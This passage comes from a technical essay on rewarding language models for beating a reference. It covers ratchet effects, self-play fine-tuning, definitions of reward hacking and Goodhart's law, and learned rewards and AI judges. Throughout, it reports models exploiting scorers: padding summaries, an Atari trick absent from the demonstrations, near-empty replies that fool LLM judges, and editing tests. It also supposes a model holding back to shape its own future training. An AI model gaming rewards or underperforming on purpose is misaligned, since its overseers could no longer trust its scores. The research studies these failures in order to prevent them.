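- Win-or-loss pays nothing for any improvement beyond the bar. It also pays nothing for improvement below it, so a student that goes from 2 to 5 gets no credit.
- The excess-only bonus gives no credit below the bar either, but it pays in full above it.
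- A capped excess with a cap of 1.5 stops at a score of 7.5.
- The win probability rises by 0.23 between 6 and 7, and by only 0.01 between 10 and 11.
- The distance penalty rewards improvement up to 6 and punishes it from there on.

A student's scores vary from one attempt to the next, so its chance of earning a win-or-loss reward changes gradually as its average score moves relative to the reference. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the reference is two points below the student's average, the student beats it 97.7% of the time, and a half-point drop in the average lowers that rate by only 4.4 percentage points. The same drop lowers the rate by 19 percentage points if the reference equals the average, and by less than 2 if the reference is two points above it, because the student rarely wins in that case. A threshold bonus is therefore most effective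 when the reference is close to the student's level.

Economists find the same problem in contracts that pay a worker for passing a review. *Midterm Review* (2026) models a worker who is tempted to coast when the standard is easy, because working slightly less barely lowers the chance of payment. The employer responds by raising the easy standard. For a language model, the KL penalty plays a role similar to the worker's effort. It grows as the model departs from the reference policy, so once a win is almost certain, further improvement increases the penalty and barely raises the reward.

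Comparing each output with many references gives a smoother reward than comparing it with one. Matrenok and colleagues base the reward on the share of reference-policy outputs that an output equals or beats. With 30 references per prompt, the reward still stops rising once an output matches the best of them. Ties can also inflate the reward. If 27 of 30 reference programs pass no tests, a new program that also passes none equals or beats 90% of them. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is only approximate when scores tie.

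A reward that stays between 0 and 1 also limits how far training can move the model. With single attempts and no ties, the best policy under this win rate never makes an output more than

1 / (β(1 − e^(−1/β)))

times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The limit is 2.3 when β is 0.5 and 10 when β is 0.1. But at 0.001, a value within the range the team tried, it is about 1,000, which is hardly a restriction.

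Whether the reward should level off depends on how far developers trust the score. Fu and colleagues argue that proxy scores above some threshold stop tracking quality, so rewards should have an upper bound. When they lowered a ceiling on the reward, proxy scores fell and win rates rose. They recommend the win-probability form, which they call Preference As Reward. They also found that, with a sigmoid-like curve applied to the score, subtracting the reference first gave higher win rates than leaving it out. This fits the invariance proof, because the subtraction comes before the curve and s_ref therefore determines which part of the curve the student is on.

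### References that rise with success

Developers may want to raise the reference as the student improves. One way is to use the student's score from the previous round as the reference, so the reward is s_t − s_(t−1). Over several rounds, the intermediate scores cancel and the rewards add up to the last score minus the starting score. An agent that weights all rounds equally therefore gets no extra reward for improving early.

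If it values the next round's reward at a fraction δ of this round's, an extra point now earns 1 and costs δ in the next round, through the higher bar. With δ at 0.9, the point is worth only 0.1. A slower adjustment helps less than one might expect. Let the reference close a fraction κ of the gap between itself and the student's score after each round. Over a long series of rounds, an extra point in one of them is then worth

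(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δκ)

With δ at 0.9, the fraction of the incentive that remains is 0.18 when κ is 0.5 and 0.53 when κ is 0.1, so moving the reference only a tenth of the way still removes almost half the incentive.

Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and much of their early work on it concerned Soviet planning. A factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one in later years, which weakened its manager's incentive to produce more now (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses the manager's choice as an optimisation over many periods, weighing higher rewards today against more ambitious targets later. Managers could also bargain over the target. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman, 1974) describes them trying to convince their superiors that output would be low, and models a reform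 that made the bonus depend on the target as well as on fulfilling it.

These models took the rule for revising targets as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, assumed that the planner can't commit to any rule. Their firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. In each of two periods, it earns a bonus for each unit above a quota. A productive firm's profit is higher when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to hide its ability by producing less in the first period. The planner can respond by paying more per unit in the first period than would be best if there were only one. Laffont and Tirole (1988) allow for a continuous range of abilities and put much more emphasis on pooling, in which firms of different ability behave alike and the planner can't tell them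 apart.

The evidence from people is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, but they almost vanished with competition in the labour market. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) suggests that, in theory, having several agents is another remedy, because a principal who exploits one of them stands to lose information later and so has a reason to keep promises. A rising target discourages effort only if it rises faster than the person's ability to meet it. Outside the laboratory, *The Ratchet Effect* used annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found that targets rose after good performance but managers then found them easier to reach, and the study rejects the ratchet hypothesis.

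All the economic models of ratcheting assume an agent that looks ahead. Ordinary training of a language model on separate prompts doesn't create one, because each output gets credit only for its own reward. The model's earlier success may have raised the reference, but the reference is fixed for the current output, so the invariance proof applies. A model that reasoned about its own future training could still hold back, though the reward would not have taught it to do so.

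A rising reference can still change what such a short-sighted student learns if the formula is nonlinear. Under win-or-loss, raising the reference from 6 to 8 changes the better strategy from the safe answer to the gamble.

The ratchet effect can also recur within a single long task. Suppose a model writes a draft and revises it, and the reward is the revision's score minus the draft's. If the draft scores 5 and the revision scores 8, the reward is 3. If the draft scores only 1 and the revision scores 8, the reward is 7. Training that applies this reward to the whole task, including the draft, will therefore favour bad first drafts. Developers can prevent this by also rewarding the draft's score, which makes the total 8 in both cases. To prevent the ratchet effect across training rounds, they can raise the reference on a schedule that doesn't depend on the model's scores.

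### Self-play fine-tuning

Updating the reference during training doesn't necessarily help a student surpass its labels. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method in which a model competes with its own previous version. It was inspired by AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who wins, SPIN always treats the reference label as the winner.

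Each round has two steps. The current model π_t writes an answer y′ to every prompt in a set that already has reference labels y. Training then produces a new model π by minimising the average of

log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = λ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − λ log( π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) )

The loss falls when the new model gives the label a higher probability than its predecessor did and gives the predecessor's answer, y′, a lower one. At the start the two models are the same, so z is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If λ is 1 and the new model doubles the label's probability and halves the probability of y′, the loss on that pair drops to 0.22. The new model then generates the answers for the next round.

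Training stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the labels. At that point any given answer turns up as the label as often as it turns up as the model's own output, so raising its probability hurts as much as it helps. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only stopping point under their assumptions, and that, in the ideal case, each round produces

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t (π_ref / π_t)^(1/λ)

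where π_ref is the distribution of the labels. Recall the demonstrator who gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better one 5% and a worse one 5%, and the student who gives the better answer 15% of the time and the ordinary one 80%. With λ at 1, a single round of SPIN brings the student back to 90, 5 and 5. With λ at 2, the better answer falls from 15% to 8.8% in the first round and keeps falling towards 5%. The method removes the student's advantage, just as pure imitation would.

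SPIN nevertheless improved the model that Chen and colleagues tested, because the model started out worse than its references. It had seven billion parameters and had already trained on dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, and the references came from the same dialogues. Before SPIN, it invented exact percentages when asked how people in Southampton commute. In the reference, OpenAI's model said that it had no current data and that buses had historically been the most popular. After one round, the model trained with SPIN dropped the percentages. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds. The gains were 2.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second, then shrank towards zero, as expected when a model approaches a fixed target.

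Later variants change the loss but keep the target. *SPACE* (2025) scores real and generated answers separately and guarantees stable convergence to the distribution of the real ones. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), which proposes another variant, notes that ordinary fine-tuning typically needs many high-quality examples to reach that distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits the model's performance, and suggest using a changing target to overcome this.

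## What counts as exploiting the reward

Under any of these formulas, a student can raise its reward by giving better answers or by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. We need a more exact definition of reward exploitation to tell the two apart, because every imperfect scorer overrates some answers and most trained models benefit from that a little.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it in two steps, both of which use a reference policy. A score s is a *correlated proxy* for the true value v if

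corr(s, v) > 0

over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Exploitation occurs when a policy π, optimised for the score, earns less true value on average than the reference policy does:

average v under π < average v under π_ref

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. The score equals the value, except that one in a thousand of the bad answers contains a phrase that makes the scorer wrongly give it 10. The correlation between score and value is still 0.91. But a policy that maximises the score will use the phrase every time. Its average score will be 10 and its average value 0, while the reference policy's average value is 0.5.

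Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward average speed, which is reasonable because higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes when people drive normally. Cars trained only on speed learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the penalty for commuting time grew about 25-fold.

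### Why the definition needs a reference policy

Without a reference policy, it is hard to define a proxy. If developers rewarded a model for −v, training would lower the true value v, but they would have rewarded the wrong thing rather than a proxy for v. The correlation requirement excludes such cases.

The reference policy also sets the threshold for exploitation. Falling short of the best possible result is too weak a criterion, since almost every model does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) similarly argues that a suboptimal system can still be beneficial. It sets the threshold for harm at the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. It grades harm below that threshold by comparing it with the loss of everything that makes the world better for people than an arbitrary state, so a robot that knocks over a vase is harmful but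 hardly catastrophic. This threshold can differ from Laidlaw and colleagues', because a model that exploits its reward and summarises worse than people do may still help a reader who would otherwise have no summary.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier definition that doesn't use a reference policy. It calls a proxy unhackable only if switching between any two policies can never raise the average proxy score while lowering the average true reward. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 5 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 6 and 10. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 5.5 on both measures. Switching to always giving the middle answer raises the proxy score to 6 but lowers the true reward to 5, so the proxy is hackable even though it ranks the answers perfectly.

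If all such random mixtures count, hardly any proxy passes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, apart from proxies that merely rescale the true reward, a proxy passes only if it or the true reward is constant. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the three-answer proxy is harmless, because the policy that maximises it always gives the best answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as the less strict of the two.

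The drawback of the looser definition is that a good correlation guarantees little. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that score and value can differ by any amount on outputs the reference policy never produces. Any answer better than all of the reference policy's own is such an output. The threshold also depends on how good the reference policy is. If that policy already exploits the score, a student can continue to do so without falling below the threshold.

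### Exploitation, overstated gains, overfitting and drift

Suppose the reference policy averages 6 on both score and value, and training has raised the student's score to 9 on the training prompts. Developers could test the student on new prompts of the same kind and have experts carefully measure the true value. The results would point to different explanations:

| Explanation | Score on new prompts | True value on new prompts |
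|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 9 | 9 |
| Overstated gain | 9 | 6.2 |
| Exploitation, by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition | 9 | 4 |
| Overfitting to the training prompts | 6 | 6 |

In ordinary overfitting, the student learns answers that work only for its training prompts. This can happen even with a perfect scorer, and testing on new prompts reveals it. That test doesn't detect exploitation, because the same trick earns a high score on new prompts too.

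A reward model can also overfit by learning accidental patterns in its training comparisons. Developers can detect this by testing it on fresh comparisons of the same kind, but a reward model that passes this test may still be exploitable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons and still be unreliable on the outputs that optimisation leads to.

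The student with a true value of 6.2 is slightly better than the reference policy, so it passes Laidlaw and colleagues' test. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) would count it as reward hacking, because its definition requires only that the proxy greatly overestimate the true reward. That definition seems too broad. A scorer that adds 3 points to every answer overestimates them all, but a constant shift doesn't change what training favours. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, therefore suggests also reporting how much the gap between score and value has grown since the start. Here it has grown from 0 to 2.8.

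Exploitation may still have occurred despite this growth, since the student could have gained two points by answering better and lost 1.8 through a trick. Wahi reports a related case from a production system, where revising a prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for a model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. True value did not fall on that measure, but the revision raised the proxy without improving the true objective.

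Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality therefore covers only exploitation that leaves developers worse off than the reference policy would. To find other exploits, developers have to know what raised the score. One test is to remove the suspected behaviour and measure both the score and the value again. If the score drops and the value doesn't, the behaviour was an exploit.

Averages can also hide drift from intent. Suppose a student earns a reward for writing a faster version of the reference program that still passes the tests. The student removes the code for a rare case that the tests omit. A correct result is worth 1, and each millisecond of running time subtracts 0.01. The reference takes 10 milliseconds and is always right, so its value is 0.90 per run. The new program takes 6 milliseconds and is wrong on one input in a thousand, so its average value per run is 0.939 minus a thousandth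 of the harm from a wrong result. If that harm is above 39, the new program is worse than the reference and the student has exploited the reward. If the harm is lower, users gain on average, but the program has still drifted from the intent if the reference handled the rare case on purpose.

A longer summary that readers prefer may be an improvement, drift, or exploitation. It is an improvement if the extra words convey the questions from the man's beach post. If the developers wanted something readable at a glance, it is drift, however much people like it. If the extra words are padding, the student has exploited readers' tendency to mistake length for substance. Calling this exploitation assumes that preference is only a proxy for what the developers want. Developers who want only readers' approval would have to call the padding an improvement.

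Finally, suppose every expert solves a geometry problem with coordinates, and the student finds a correct three-line proof from symmetry. The unfamiliar method is no evidence of exploitation, because the experts wanted a correct proof and the student supplied one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward", which could include this proof if read literally. Using symmetry would be drift only if the reference solutions were meant to teach coordinates.

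### How much of a high score is error

Even with no trick available, scores above the reference deserve less trust than they seem to. Let an answer's score be s = v + e, where the value v and the error e are independent and normally distributed. Measure all three from the reference policy's average, so that each has a mean of zero. The expected value of an answer with score s is then

E[v | s] = s × cov(v, s) / var(s) = s × var(v) / (var(v) + var(e))

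The covariance of v and s is simply var(v), because the error is independent of the value. The rest of the score is error, so the expected share of error in an observed excess is

var(e) / (var(v) + var(e))

If value and error have equal standard deviations, error accounts for 50% of the score gap on average, so an answer that scores 4 points above the reference is on average only 2 points better. If the error's standard deviation is twice as large, its variance is four times as large, so error accounts for 80% of the gap and the same answer is on average only 0.8 points better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this result for reward models.

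The formula also applies below the reference, where a low score is partly bad luck. These errors don't cancel out in training, because training favours answers with high scores. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With 30 options, it is too high by about 2 standard deviations.

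Win rates against the reference are no harder to exploit. If a model draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer outscores a fresh reference answer with probability n/(n + 1), a result that *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites. With nine answers, the win rate is 90%, even if the scores are random numbers.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, suggests that Bayes' rule makes this the easiest kind of error to correct. If value and error are normally distributed, the correction is to multiply each answer's excess over the reference by the share of its variance that comes from value. When every answer has the same error spread, this leaves the ranking unchanged and works like a larger β in the KL penalty. The correction matters more when the spreads differ. Suppose an ordinary answer scores 2 above the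 reference and its error has the same spread as value, while an unusual answer scores 3 above and its error has twice that spread. Their expected gains are 1 and 0.6, so the ordinary answer is better. Scorers have usually seen few unusual answers, so their errors on them are probably larger.

### When a higher score means a lower value

In the normal model, the expected true value keeps rising as the excess score rises. With equal spreads, raising the excess score from 4 to 8 raises the expected true value from 2 to 4, so the student still improves, but by only half the apparent gain.

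Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and optimised against the smaller ones. The scores given by the large model first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimisation* as the regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. An overoptimised model may still be better than its reference. If its true reward has risen from the reference's 6 to 8 and then fallen to 7, it doesn't yet meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

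Errors that depend on value don't by themselves explain the fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow value and error to be correlated but keep both normal. Expected value then changes with the score at a rate of

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a and b are the variances of value and error, and c is their covariance. The rate is negative only if a + c is negative. But a + c is the covariance of value and score, so in that case the score was never a correlated proxy. For selection on a correlated proxy to lower the value, the relation between the two must be different at high scores from what it is at ordinary ones.

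This change is the subject of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

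- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the normal model.
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relation between score and value no longer holds.
- *Causal*: somebody changes the score by a route that bypasses the value, such as padding summaries because good ones tend to be long.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, acts on the measure. In a story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

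Value can fall when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add independent errors that follow a power law. As they select for higher scores, the average value rises at first, then drops sharply back towards 0.5, where it started. This happens because only a huge error can produce a huge score, and huge errors are as common among bad answers as among good ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for language models, in which the reward grows without limit while the value is no higher than the base model's.

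Independent errors of this kind eliminate the gain but don't push the value below the reference. The value falls below it only if the largest errors favour bad answers, as when the phrase that earns 10 points occurs only in bad ones. If the phrase were equally common in good answers and earned 10 points there too, half of the answers with that score would be good, as under the reference policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a continuous case in which large errors accompany low values, and the expected value falls to its minimum.

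The value can also fall because the student gives up value to increase the error in the score. Suppose an answer has room for nine sentences. A sentence of content adds 1 to both score and value, while a sentence of flattery adds 1.5 to the score and nothing to the value. Reference answers vary in length but typically have four sentences of content and two of flattery, for a score of 7 and a value of 4. If the student first writes longer answers in the same proportions, it reaches six sentences of content and three of flattery, for a score of 10.5 and a value of 6. The answer is then full, so the student can raise the score further only by replacing content with flattery. Nine sentences of flattery have a score of 13.5 and a value of 0.

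For language models, such trade-offs may matter more than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores were broadly consistent with light tails, but they think the errors are probably not independent of quality.

A high correlation between the measure and the goal offers limited protection. When errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14% of candidates, while selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is, with a correlation of 0.8 between measure and goal. Among 100,000 settings, the best achieved 56,539 on the goal, while the one with the highest measured score achieved only 986 on the goal.

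### Do surpassing rewards invite exploitation?

The argument that they do has five premises:

1. A surpassing reward pays more for scores above the reference.
2. The evidence that the score tracks value comes mostly from answers like the reference.
3. Among the answers that the student could learn to give, some score far above their value.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores.
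5. At some point, raising the error becomes easier than raising the value.

So a student that trains for long enough will probably exploit the reward.

The first premise applies to more than surpassing rewards, since training on the raw score creates the same incentive as the difference form. Developers can weaken the second premise by collecting new judgments on the student's own answers, though they have to keep doing so as the student changes. The fifth premise is the least certain, because a poor reference leaves plenty of room for real improvement and training may stop before the student has made all of it. Gao and colleagues, for example, found that the early gains in their experiments were real.

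Critics can also reject the third premise, and they are right about tasks that have an exact check. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof checker can establish that a proof follows from its axioms. If the score equals the value for every possible answer, there is no error to exploit, however long training lasts.

Few goals have a check like that. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose designers would have to measure arrival time, comfort, compliance with traffic law and much else, then weigh them against each other. Many checks that seem exact are also partial. Wahi notes that a test suite covers only some of a program's requirements, and a student that can edit the tests doesn't have to meet even the requirements they cover. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies training with supposedly verifiable rewards, concludes that an imperfect signal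 and enough optimisation pressure can produce reward hacking in otherwise well-behaved models.

A stronger check can still remove a particular exploit. If the student had to prove that its faster program matches the reference program's output on every input, it could not drop the rare case. Nobody has a comparable proof that a summary of the beach post conveys what the man wanted to ask.

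## How "better than the reference" is scored, and how the scores are exploited

When no exact check exists, developers can estimate whether an answer beats its reference by measuring its similarity to the reference, fitting a reward to ranked examples, using a language model as a judge, or, if the answer is a program, timing how fast it runs. Each method misjudges some answers in its own way, and those errors determine which exploits training can find.

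### Similarity to the reference

Many automatic scores for text count the words that an answer shares with its reference. The simplest version of ROUGE, a common score for summaries, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary. The reference here is the man's summary of his beach post, which has 21 words. The clearer summary by the preference-trained model contains 11 of them, so it scores 52%. A copy of the man's summary with "terrified" changed to "thrilled" scores 95%, although it keeps the misleading opening and gets his mood wrong.

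A score based on similarity to the reference can't measure improvement on it, because the reference already gets the maximum of 100%. The score can still help a student well below the reference, but it becomes less useful as the student improves. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from imitation-trained models, ROUGE matched the labellers' preferences about 57% of the time. On summaries from the preference-trained models, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. They also optimised ROUGE directly by generating several summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one. Quality peaked sooner than with a reward model, and at a much lower level.

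Rewarding the student for the probability it gives to the reference answer has the same ceiling as cross-entropy. Stiennon and colleagues tried a related score, the probability that a model trained to imitate human summaries gives to a summary. On the preference-trained model's summaries, this score agreed with labellers at most half the time, compared with 62% for the reward models.

A similarity score can also be learned. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge model reads an answer and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set and not from the student. That probability is the student's reward, and the judge keeps training as the student changes. The judge never sees the student's reasoning, so the student can reason in any way that leads to reference-like answers. If reference answers and student answers are equally common in the judge's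 training, an ideal judge's estimate for an answer y is

D(y) = p_ref(y) / ( p_ref(y) + π(y) )

where p_ref is the distribution of the references and π is the student's. Recall the demonstrator who gives a better answer 5% of the time and the student who gives it 15% of the time. The student's reward for the better answer is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, while the ordinary answer earns 0.53. Training therefore makes the better answer rarer, just as pure imitation would.

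### Rewards fitted to ranked demonstrations

To reward something better than every demonstration, a score has to capture what makes one demonstration better than another. T-REX, a method that Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learns this from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment, and J(τ) is the total for a demonstration τ. For each pair in which τ_j ranks above τ_i, the loss is

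−log( exp J(τ_j) / ( exp J(τ_i) + exp J(τ_j) ) )

The loss is 0.31 if the learned reward totals 2 for the better demonstration and 1 for the worse one, and 1.31 if those totals are reversed. A second stage trains a new agent by reinforcement learning on the learned reward.

The loss doesn't require the best demonstration to be good. Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running 10, 20 and 30 metres, ranked from worst to best. A reward of one point per metre fits the ranking, and it gives a 60-metre run twice the total of the best demonstration. But if the robot also stayed upright longer in the longer runs, a reward for staying upright might fit just as well, and it would give no credit for running faster. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell which reward the designers meant.

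Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game they used 12 recordings of partly trained agents, ranked by true score, and hid the score display from the network. The new agent outscored the best recording in seven games. In Breakout it averaged 221, while the best recording scored 32. These averages come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the method usually performs. When crowd workers compared the recordings in place of the true-score ranking, between 63% and 88% of the resulting rankings were correct, depending on the game, and the agent still beat the demonstrator in five games.

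Some of the wins look less impressive on inspection. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner, not for winning. Pong still counts as a success because the agent averaged −2 and the best recording scored −6. In Q*bert, the agent scored 32,346 against the best recording's 800 by repeatedly making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the recordings. In the eighth game, Hero, the agent scored 0 and the best recording scored 13,235.

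T-REX needs somebody to rank the demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed this requirement with D-REX. D-REX trains a clone of the demonstrator by imitation, then records it playing with different fractions of its actions chosen at random. The clone performs about as well as the demonstrator's average when there is no noise, and its performance generally declines as noise increases, until all its actions are random. D-REX ranks the less noisy recordings above the noisier ones and fits a reward to that ranking, as T-REX does.

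The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. A simulated running robot scored 973, against 188 for the best demonstration. The exception was Pong, where the agent scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q*bert the agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points, so the reported average gain of 39% across the Atari games excludes that game.

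Adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions disrupts its bad habits as well as its skills. If the demonstrator always pauses needlessly before a jump, noise disrupts both the pause and the jump, and the learned reward may credit both.

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which an agent trained on a learned reward is certain to beat its demonstrator:

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

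The left side is how much less true reward the demonstrator earns than the best possible policy. On the right, e is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment, γ is the discount on later rewards, and d measures how differently the trained agent and the best policy behave. With e at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the last term is 2. The guarantee then excludes any demonstrator less than 2 points short of the best possible total, and covering a better demonstrator requires a more accurate learned reward.

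### Learned rewards under further training

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured how well learned rewards hold up as training moves agents away from the examples the rewards were learned from. Their agents first imitated demonstrations in nine games. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the agent and the reward model trained together as new comparisons came in. The agents beat pure imitation in most games and exceeded human performance in two.

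The team then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, the true score dropped only temporarily, because the annotator saw the exploit in the clips and marked it down.

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that keeping a person involved in training prevents reward exploitation in Atari games. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because in most runs the annotator was a program that knew the true score, so the agent could not fool it. Human annotators did clearly worse than the program in three games. Some annotators tried to reward promising exploration and instead created what the team calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

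Summaries show the same pattern. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries by the larger preference-trained model, compared with 23% of the human references. The largest gain was in coverage of the post's important points. But when the team used an earlier reward model and gradually weakened the KL penalty, quality improved at first and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

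One of the reward model's errors was a bias towards longer summaries. The team asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the model scored the edited versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time overall, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred them. When the edit made a summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A student could therefore gain reward by adding words that readers don't want.

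### Judges that see the reference answer

Since those experiments, developers have increasingly used language models as judges. In the simplest setup, the judge reads the question, the student's answer and the reference answer, then decides whether the two answers agree. This should be easier than judging quality, because the judge only has to compare the answers.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed. The student's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of phrases that announce a solution without giving one, but the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, kept marking them correct. The team then tested a range of judges on ten replies without content, including single punctuation marks. On questions from many subjects, the most successful reply fooled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 80% of the time, GPT-4o 29%,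 Anthropic's Claude 4 about 4% and OpenAI's o1 about 3%.

Even the low rates can matter in training. If a student solves 2% of a set of hard problems, an empty reply that passes 3% of the time earns more reward on average than an honest attempt.

Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help, and larger judges were often easier to fool. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. The team's main remedy was to retrain the judge on 160,000 ordinary examples plus the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled as wrong. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty replies, including kinds that were not in the new training data, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may also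 accept a wrong answer because it is very long.

A correct reference can still make a judge more accurate. In *ExpRL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter judge had an error rate of 17.8% on mathematics with the correct reference and 39.2% without one. A judge more than three times as large did hardly any better in either case. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an error rate of nearly 49% even with the correct reference. On programming tasks the reference made little difference, perhaps because the judge can infer what a program does from its code.

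Judges without a reference are easier to exploit. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems with a judge that saw the question and the answer but no reference. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Zhou argues that such a judge measures how plausible an answer looks. Asking the judge to recalculate made little difference, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the answer it was judging.

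*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a similar order of steps for open-ended questions. A copy of the model from before training writes its own answer, then decides whether the student's answer is better, and the student gets a win-or-loss reward. This reward is meant to keep answers from becoming less helpful while another part of the reward makes them more factual. It is unclear whether writing an answer first protects the judge equally well when there is no single right answer, because Zhou's experiment used problems that have one.

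A judge can also harm a model by rejecting good answers. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, though it still got 94% right when Yue blocked the option of not answering. Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

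Wrong answers that a judge accepted had a much narrower effect, because the model memorised each one only for its own question. This is probably because refusing works on any similar question, while a wrong capital fits only one. Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem. In this report's terms, the problem is drift from intent rather than exploitation, because the model gave up correct answers that the judge would not reward.

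### Rubrics

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. If every weight w_k is positive, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

where g_k is 1 if the judge considers criterion k met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for explaining how to relieve neck strain and 6 for advising less time on the phone. An answer that does only the first earns 9/15, or 0.6. A student can earn the other 0.4 by giving the advice, or by writing something that the judge mistakes for it.

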